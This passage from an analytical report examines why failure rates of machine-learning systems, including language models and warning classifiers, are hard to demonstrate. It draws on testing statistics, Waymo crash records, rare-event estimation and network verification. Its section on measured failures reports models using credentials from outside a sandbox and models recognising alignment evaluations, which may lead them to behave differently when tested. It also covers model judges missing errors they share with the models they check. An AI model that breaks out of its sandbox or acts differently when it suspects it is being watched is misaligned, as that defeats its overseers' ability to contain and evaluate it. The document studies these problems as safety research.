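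Fixing each fault as it appears can also take impractically long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time required using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program's failure probability had fallen from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the best of the six programs, finding the last fault would take 45,000 years.

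Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system (*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993). Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because testers find the frequent faults first, leaving the rarer ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

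They also asked what a tester with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for *t*₀ hours without failure. Their answer is

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. It would need to run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of running a billion more.

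Evidence about how developers built the system can't make up for the shortfall in testing. If a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding in the next one. After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the method fails next time. The same limit applies to the "learning assurance" that European aviation regulators propose, at least until it has a long history of success.

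Engineers also can't assume that software that passes a harder test will pass an easier one, as they often can with hardware. A beam that holds twice its normal load will hold the normal load. But software failures usually come from particular combinations of inputs, so a classifier may cope with heavy sensor noise and still fail on a clear image of an unusual cloud.

### What cheap tests change

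Butler and Finelli noticed an exception to their argument. A system that receives few inputs in use has few chances to fail, so it can meet the requirement with a higher probability of failure per input. The table gives the average testing time before the first failure for the same ten-hour requirement, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs received in use | Average time to the first failure in testing |
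|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They left out the slow systems because systems that control machinery are seldom so slow, and a slow system usually takes longer to test. But an officer might ask a language model to summarise intelligence reports only once a day. Developers can run a thousand copies of a model at once, which would cut the 32 years to 12 days.

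At an invented price of one cent a query, the three million queries needed to support a claim of one in a million per query would cost $30,000, so the number of tests is no longer the main obstacle for that claim. Stricter claims can still require too many tests. For the hypothetical classifier that judges once a second, the strictest limit was 10⁻¹⁸ per judgement. At a million tests a second, showing that the classifier met that limit would take about 95,000 years. Testing against its loosest limit, 10⁻⁸, would take five minutes at the same rate.

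A large number of tests can be misleading. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a developer can ask the same question many times and get different answers. But if a million queries come from only 100 scenarios, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, the effective number of tests is close to 100. The bound is then about 3 per cent instead of 3 in a million.

Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing the answer. A million summaries are too many for people to read, so developers use another program to mark them. If the marker catches a fraction *g* of the failures, a run of *n* tests with no detected failures gives a bound of 3/(*g* × *n*). A marker that misses half the failures only doubles the bound. But if the marker is another language model with the same blind spots,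 *g* could be close to zero for the failures that matter.

### Inputs that the tests leave out

The bound holds only if the test inputs come from the operating profile. Littlewood and Strigini state that any prediction from test results depends on this condition, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Let *u* be the share of real inputs that are of a kind absent from the tests. The overall failure probability is

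P(failure) = (1 − *u*) × P(failure | tested kind) + *u* × P(failure | untested kind)

Suppose a developer runs three million tests without a failure, and 1 per cent of real inputs are of an untested kind. The tests limit the first probability to one in a million. They put no limit on the second, which could be as high as 1:

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The developer can claim only that the system fails on no more than about 1 in 100 inputs. Three billion more tests of the same kind would not strengthen that claim. To support a claim of one failure in a million inputs overall, the developer would need to know that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the untested inputs, even if it never fails on the others.

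The table gives the overall failure probability for other assumptions, keeping one in a million for the tested kind.

| Share of real inputs absent from the tests | If the system always fails on them | If it fails on 1 in 10 | If it fails on 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

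Assuming that the system always fails on unfamiliar inputs is pessimistic, and most developers would expect it to do much better. But that expectation is a judgement about how the system behaves outside its tests, and the three million clean results don't support it.

For a nuclear warning system, the untested inputs are likely to be those that arrive in a crisis. An average error rate over all judgements can almost completely hide errors on these inputs. One day of crisis in 30 years accounts for about 1 in 11,000 of the classifier's judgements. Suppose the classifier gives a false alarm once in 1,000 judgements on that day and never at any other time. Its average false-alarm rate over the 30 years is about 1 in 11 million, which looks excellent, but it raises about 86 false alarms on the day of the crisis.

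A separate limit per crisis, like Walske's limit per accident, would avoid this averaging. But testing a limit of one in a million would take three million independent crises. There have been only a handful, and each involved different weapons, sensors and leaders.

Developers can simulate as many crises as they like, which is a good way to find faults because even a very unlikely crisis can expose one. But they can't measure a failure probability well this way, because the simulated crises contain only what their designers thought of, in proportions the designers chose. Makers of driverless cars can at least check their simulators against plenty of real driving, while developers of a crisis simulator have almost nothing to check it against.

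Running the classifier beside an existing warning system, with nobody acting on its output, is a better source of real inputs. At one judgement per second, a year would provide 31.5 million. If none was a false alarm and the judgements were independent, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 10 million. But if conditions typically persist for a thousand seconds, the year contains only about 31,500 separate trials, and the bound is about 1 in 10,500 for each thousand-second period. If the year was quiet, the test would also not show how the classifier performs in a crisis.

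### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the largest published operating record of a safety-critical system that relies on machine learning. In 2016, collecting such a record seemed likely to take far too long. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. At the time, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles.

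The test would take longer if the cars had some fatal crashes, as any real fleet would. Estimating their fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

Google's project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. It publishes confidence intervals only as charts, so the counts and intervals below are calculated from its figures using the same statistical method. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

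| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Rate per million miles (95 per cent interval) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |

This is good evidence that the cars crash less often than people do on the streets where they drive. The result has also been stable. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier study found an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and the reduction is now 82 per cent after 38 times as many miles.

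Waymo produced these figures itself, but others can check the crash reports, which federal rules require. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for humans. The institute still depended on Waymo for the mileage, and it couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

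Waymo's record supports a claim that its injury rate is below one in a million per mile. For serious injuries, the upper end of the interval is about 1 in 31 million miles. For deaths, Waymo has now driven almost as far as RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

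The aviation limit, one in a billion per hour, would take much more testing to demonstrate. At RAND's 25 miles per hour, Waymo's mileage amounts to about 11 million hours. Even with no failures of any kind in those hours, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.8 in 10 million per hour, about 280 times looser than the aviation limit. Showing that a system meets that limit would take about 75 billion miles without a failure.

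The record also covers a limited range of driving conditions, because Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and its cities get no appreciable snow. Still, Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly encounter unusual situations, such as pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles or drivers who run red lights. A nuclear warning system has far fewer emergencies to learn from.

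On a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called RAND's 400-year figure "silly" and pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation at all, before there is a large fleet to learn from. For a national warning system, Jones's objection fails even once the system is operating, because there will never be 100,000 such systems.

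### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Engineers always know something about how a system works before they test it, and Bayesian methods can take that knowledge into account. These methods start from a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure probability is before testing, but engineers can rarely justify a complete one. They might defend "we are 90 per cent sure that it meets its design goal", but not a curve that covers every possible value. If they pick a convenient curve, it may be more optimistic than they intended.

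Conservative Bayesian inference asks them only for the statement they can defend. It then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for driverless cars. Let ε be the design goal, θ the engineers' confidence that the system meets it, and *p* the looser limit that they want to claim. After *n* clean tests, the worst case is a system that either just meets the goal or just misses the limit, because those two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart. The odds that it is within the limit are then approximately

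θ/(1 − θ) × e^(*n* × (*p* − ε))

The first factor is the confidence that engineers bring to the tests, and the second is what the tests add.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many fatality-free miles self-driving cars need to support the claim that they are as safe as human drivers, when the goal was to make them a hundred times safer. Someone already 90 per cent confident that the cars meet that goal needs 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million, while someone only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

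The next table applies the formula to a claim of one in a million per query, when the design goal is one in 100 million.

| Prior confidence that the system meets its goal | Clean tests for 95 per cent confidence in one in a million |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5.2 million |
| 50 per cent | 3.0 million |
| 90 per cent | 0.75 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

Strong prior evidence cuts the number of tests by a factor of four, which could save years of driving but wouldn't reduce millions of tests to thousands. In the last row, the engineer is already 95 per cent sure and needs no tests to claim 95 per cent confidence, so the claim rests entirely on the earlier evidence. No number of tests without a failure can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the engineers have not specified how likely the system is to do better than that goal.

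Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in a billion hours would take about 750 million hours without a failure, assuming the same 90 per cent confidence that the system meets a goal a hundred times stricter. That is around 70 times the hours Waymo has driven.

Conservative assumptions can also require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that must have a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a standard prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free tests. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that prior assigns to three ranges of values, and assumes the worst about everything else, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000.

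The method therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. An assessor may reasonably think a small conventional program has no faults, and that possibility supports claims about how it will behave far into the future. Hardly anyone would think a large neural network has no faults. Zhao and colleagues instead look for confidence in the car's simple safety systems, which don't use machine learning and which engineers can check by established methods.

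### Measured failure rates of language models

The most worrying failures of current language models are often common enough to count directly. Anthropic tested its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

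A rate of 3.1 per cent is 31,000 times one in a million, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic set up the scenarios to give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and such opportunities may be rare in ordinary use, so the true rate there could be far lower. Nobody can work out that rate from the 3.1 per cent without knowing how often such opportunities arise and how closely they resemble the scenarios.

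Some models can also tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic says such suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

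If a model recognises tests, they may provide far less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a model passes three million tests without a failure but recognises 96 per cent of them, and behaves more carefully when it does. Only the other 120,000 tests show how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real. The bound becomes

3 / 120,000 = 1 in 40,000

That bound is 25 times looser than the one in a million the developer seemed to have shown. It also holds only if the developer can tell which tests the model recognised as tests, which is difficult if the model's output doesn't show it.

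The institute's figure doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better. A model might suspect that it is being tested and act no differently, or it might be equally suspicious in real use. In either case, the test results would apply to real use. Developers can investigate this by making tests more realistic and comparing the results. Until they have, they can't assume that three million tests without a failure are as strong evidence of safety as three million real uses without one.

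### Starting again after an update

The measured rate fell by a factor of about 13 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. This was an improvement, but it shows that one version's record may be a poor guide to the next. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour on any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly.

Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty for repairs to ordinary software. A fix may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the fault could make the program. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

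Developers often restart the test count after a repair as if the earlier failure had never happened. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule, under which developers count the failure and assume the repair changed nothing. With the standard prior in their example, one failure raises the total number of tests required from 4,602 to 9,229.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because, it explains, separating them would leave too few miles for each version. The combined record is reasonable evidence of the service's past effect on road safety, but weaker evidence about the next version, for which Waymo relies on a separate safety review.

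The more certain engineers are that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, the more of the old version's record they can count. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose software is updated after it has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles needed for their claim. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs 19 million more, and if they are 80 per cent sure, about 170 million.

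The last figure is more than twice what the original version needed from scratch, because engineers had 90 per cent confidence that the original met its design goal but believe only that the new version is probably no worse. If they could directly justify 90 per cent confidence that the new version meets the goal, they could start again with 69 million.

A developer who retrains a warning classifier every month can easily run three million simulated tests on each version. But each version will be replaced before it can run silently on real sensor data for a year.

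## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A developer who can't run enough tests before the next update can try to learn more from each test, or to reason about the system without running it. Researchers have found several ways to do this, but each substitutes an assumption for the missing tests, so anyone who relies on the resulting figure has to judge that assumption too.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

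Hydrologists estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of records by studying how the largest floods are distributed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to language models.

A model may answer a query safely once and harmfully on the thousandth attempt, because its output is partly random. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for a few hundred queries, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the highest value among a much larger number of queries.

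Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The scaling rule is

−ln Q(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where the constants *C* and *k* come from the ten highest values. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in queries should shrink it by a third again.

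| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who tried the 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the rule mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to nearly 1,000 times as many. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72 per cent were within a factor of ten. Thirty-four per cent were too low. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring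 every possible harmful answer would have taken far more computation.

They also gave a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on the questions where developers most need a forecast, those where no prompt in the small sample had made the model favour the bad answer.

Errors of this size are tolerable when predicting whether a problem will appear once millions of people use a model, but they are too large for checking a strict limit. If a forecast of 1 in a million is too low by a factor of 50, the true figure is 1 in 20,000.

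The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, and that failures too rare to appear in the tests follow the pattern of the most extreme test results. The second assumption can fail without any sign in the data. The warning classifier, for example, scores sensor readings and raises an alarm above a cutoff of 6. In a million harmless readings, a developer would see few scores above 5, but could extend the tail of the distribution and correctly forecast one false alarm in a billion. Now suppose that one reading in 10 million contains an unusual kind of glare that scores 8. There is a 90 per cent chance that the developer's million readings include no such glare. The forecast would then still be one in a billion, but the true rate would be a hundred times higher. Sandia's engineers had the same problem with charred circuit boards, which opened a path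 that had not appeared in any earlier data.

### Importance sampling

Testers can also use importance sampling, which means deliberately oversampling dangerous inputs and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose cloud glare affects 1 reading in 10,000, and the classifier gives a false alarm on 1 in 100 of those readings and on no others. The true false-alarm rate is then one in a million, so testing 10,000 randomly chosen readings would almost certainly produce no false alarms.

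The tester instead assembles 10,000 readings of which half contain glare. About 50 of them cause false alarms. Glare is 5,000 times as common in this set as in real use, so each false alarm counts for only 1/5,000:

50 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

It would take 50 million ordinary readings to produce as many false alarms. In general, if an input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and *q*(*x*) in the test set, the tester gives each failure the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), adds up the weights, and divides by the number of tests.

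This gives the right answer on average, as long as the test set could include every kind of input that causes a failure, but a single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose that jamming, which the tester hasn't considered, affects one reading in 100,000 and always causes a false alarm. The true rate is then 11 in a million. But the 5,000 readings without glare have only a 5 per cent chance of including any jamming, so the tester will usually still report about one in a million.

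Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried the method on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight specified kinds of random text and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next word or word fragment. To find the true probabilities, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then tested each estimation method on outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using only 65,536 runs per estimate, and importance sampling did best.

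However, Wu and Hilton compared the methods only after adjusting the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer facing a real rare failure wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as exactly zero, which an official could easily mistake for perfect safety.

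Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied realistic chat models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when it answered each 10,000 times. To measure such probabilities with less computation, the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it.

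This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 direct tests with no failures support an upper bound of only 6 in 1,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial answers that seem to be moving towards the rare event.

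Angell and colleagues report some estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, but they checked their method against only 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000. An accurate estimate for one request is also a poor guide to similar requests. When they had another model reword a question about spreading xenophobia, the worst of 25 versions raised one model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

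### Calculating from the network's internal workings

Importance sampling requires finding failures before weighting them, and Wu and Hilton point out that finding them can be impossible even when their probability is easy to work out. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. It isn't feasible to find an input that gives a chosen code, but it's easy to estimate how often that code will appear by treating the codes as random.

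For this reason they also tried to estimate probabilities from activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Their best method of this type splits each recorded set of activations into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This produces 4.3 billion artificial sets from 65,536 recorded ones, enough to reveal events as rare as one in a billion.

The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton chose parts that are uncorrelated, which rules out a linear relationship but not other kinds of dependence. Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs. For a safety limit, overestimating a probability is still better than estimating it as zero.

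Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. If each of seven stages has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10 million. The stages don't have to be independent, because each probability is conditional on reaching the previous stage. The estimates were less biased, but they varied more widely around the true values. The method also relies on a fitted description of which activations can occur, and some of those it explores may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu tested it on the same tiny models, and they call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not guarantees.

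Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit laboratory, estimated the probability of rare events without sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, they calculate how a network's weights transform the whole distribution of inputs, layer by layer. Using about as much computing as 5,700 samples would need, they estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30 per cent. Direct sampling with that much computing would usually have produced no such event.

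The networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a simple bell curve. Training gives weights a structure that the calculation doesn't take into account, and nobody yet knows how to extend the calculation to trained networks. If somebody works that out, engineers could derive a failure probability from how a network works, much as they now derive a capacitor's failure in a fire from its materials, though they would still have to describe the inputs the network will receive.

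### Proving that a network cannot fail

For some networks, engineers can go beyond estimating the probability of failure and prove that the outputs have a required property for every input in a given region. They use a verifier, a program that tries to find either such a proof or an input that breaks the property.

Most verifiers calculate the range of values that each layer can produce. Suppose an alarm score is 2*a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1. The score can't exceed 2, so an alarm with a cutoff of 3 won't sound for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. If the calculated ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the input region and checks each piece.

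The best-known example is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each receives five numbers describing the situation and chooses one of five advisories. A property to prove might be that the network never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead. The first proofs about these networks took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In a 2026 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds for each of 186 such problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

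The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. The table gives four examples.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier had to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 | Flight stays stable in a given range of states |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advisories obey stated rules |
| Small image transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
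| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives small changes, to between one pixel and all of them |

The winning program found a proof or a counterexample for 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. For image networks, however, each proof covers only one picture and slight alterations of it, which is less than a warning system needs. One network, trained to be easy to verify, labelled 84 per cent of test pictures correctly, but a verifier could guarantee the correct label for only 66 per cent when every colour value could shift by up to 2 parts in 255. The transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models, had two or three layers and were right about 60 per cent of the time even on unaltered pictures.

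Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported result from the competition's winner and 94 from the program in fourth place. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the processor running the network rounds its numbers, so a borderline result may not hold in practice. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### What AI-written proofs change

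In 2026, AI systems became much better at writing long mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. They have also begun to improve verification. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition, with 97 per cent of the winner's score and no recorded wrong results.

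This progress will probably make it possible to prove things about larger networks with less computation, and machine-checked proofs would remove most of the worry about faulty verifiers. But if a classifier fails somewhere in the region, no valid proof can show that it doesn't, and a better prover will only find the failure sooner. There are also limits to speed. One of the competition's benchmarks encodes logic puzzles of a notoriously hard type as neural networks. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve all those puzzles quickly too, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

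The bigger obstacle is stating exactly what to prove. Unlike a mathematical conjecture, the claim "the classifier never mistakes anything else for a missile" isn't exact until someone defines, in terms of sensor values, everything that isn't a missile. If anyone could write that definition, there would be little need to train a classifier. Defining what makes a summary of an intelligence report misleading is even harder.

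Developers can often specify part of what they want, for instance that a classifier must never raise an alarm below a certain brightness. A proof that the classifier meets such a specification is useful but, like a series of tests without failures, it puts no limit on failures on other kinds of input.

### Risk assessment and expert judgement

Assessors can still estimate the probability of a failure when nobody can measure it or prove a limit on it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts the nuclear industry's method to AI systems and extends it to cover effects on society as well as technical failures.

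*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, explains why the original method fits AI poorly. The method works when analysts can list in advance the ways a system may fail, but language models operate in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and their failures can hide that anything has gone wrong. The report still describes the adapted framework as robust and defensible, although a defensible assessment can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

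These probabilities usually come from structured expert judgement, in which several specialists estimate each probability separately, give ranges, and explain their reasons before someone combines the answers. Suppose they put the chance that other sensors fail to contradict a false alarm between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and give the same range for the chance that leaders then order a launch. The chance of both is then between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. That range is too wide to check against a limit, but the exercise shows which two quantities most need research.

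Estimates are well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. A few hundred predictions can test that. If each event has a one-in-a-million chance, it takes a million predictions to expect even one event. There seems to be no published evidence that experts' estimates of rare AI failures are calibrated at any level. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, measured the typical error of their statistical forecasts by comparing them with what happened.

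### Which method could replace the physical premises

The weapon designers' premises rest on properties such as melting temperature, so they apply even to fires that nobody has tried. Equivalent premises for a machine-learning system must also apply to inputs that nobody has tried. Extrapolation and importance sampling can't provide this, because their estimates apply only to a particular population of inputs. Expert judgement can cover any input, but no physical law or measurement supports the number it produces.

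A proof holds for untried inputs, however often each one occurs, so a classifier with a proved property will keep it in a crisis as well as in normal conditions. Developers can also rerun the proof on every retrained version, which takes minutes for the collision-avoidance networks rather than a year of silent operation.

The strongest case is a small network with a few physically meaningful inputs. For some controllers with two to six inputs, competition entrants had to prove safety properties across every state in which the controllers would operate, not just near recorded examples. A warning system might use a similar network as a final check. The network could take the measured speed, acceleration and brightness of a suspected missile, and its developers could prove that it never confirms an object moving too slowly to be a missile. This property would be a premise much like the weapon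 designers' claim that a closed barrier keeps out stray electricity.

Large image classifiers and language models are a long way from this kind of proof, because their inputs are pixels and words, and nobody can define the safe region in those terms. Even for the small network, the proof covers only how the network handles the sensor readings it receives, not whether those readings are correct. If a faulty sensor reports a slow object as a fast one, the network can satisfy the proved rule and still confirm a false alarm.

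Even with a better prover, the two cases would still differ, because weapon designers could choose an arming signal that accidents are very unlikely to imitate, while the designers of a warning system have to accept whatever a missile looks like. In 1983, a warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles.

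## Combining safeguards around a machine-learning system

A developer who can't show that one learned component fails less than once in a million cases may propose using two. Suppose that two warning classifiers each give a false alarm once in 1,000 cases, and the system raises an alarm only when both do. Multiplying the rates gives one in a million but, as with strong links, that is valid only if the failures are independent. If the second classifier errs in half of the cases where the first does, the joint rate is

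10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

Both then err together once in 2,000 cases, 500 times as often as multiplication predicts. The second classifier has only halved the false-alarm rate.

### How often language models err together

There are no public measurements of correlated errors in warning classifiers, but there are many for language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

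These percentages give the chance that two models agree when both are wrong. This matters for a system that compares answers, because it can detect a problem only if the wrong answers differ. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the classifier example instead needs the chance that a second model errs when the first does.

Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors on both leaderboards. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 13 percentage points higher.

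Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

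In the same study, nine models marked other models' answers, a common way to check a model's work. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from a more accurate Llama model. A model that checks another is therefore likely to miss some of the errors they share.

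More recent models also make strongly dependent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with a reference choice. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but any two were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. At an error rate of about 8 per cent, when one model was wrong, a given other model was also wrong about six times in ten. A majority vote of the three was wrong in 6.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 1.8 per cent if their errors had been independent.

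The assumption that the second classifier also fails in half the cases where the first one fails is therefore realistic for language models, at least at error rates of several per cent. Nobody has shown whether their failures are as strongly dependent when errors happen once in 1,000 cases.

### Doubts about the measurements

Mistakes in the reference answers could produce much of this pattern. If a reference answer is wrong and all three models are right, the test records three simultaneous errors. Suppose that 4 per cent of the reference answers are wrong and that the models otherwise err independently 4 per cent of the time. Two models would then appear to err together about 6.5 times as often as independence predicts, which is close to what Hossain and colleagues found. Wrong reference answers could also make accurate models look more alike, because they account for a larger share of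 those models' apparent errors.

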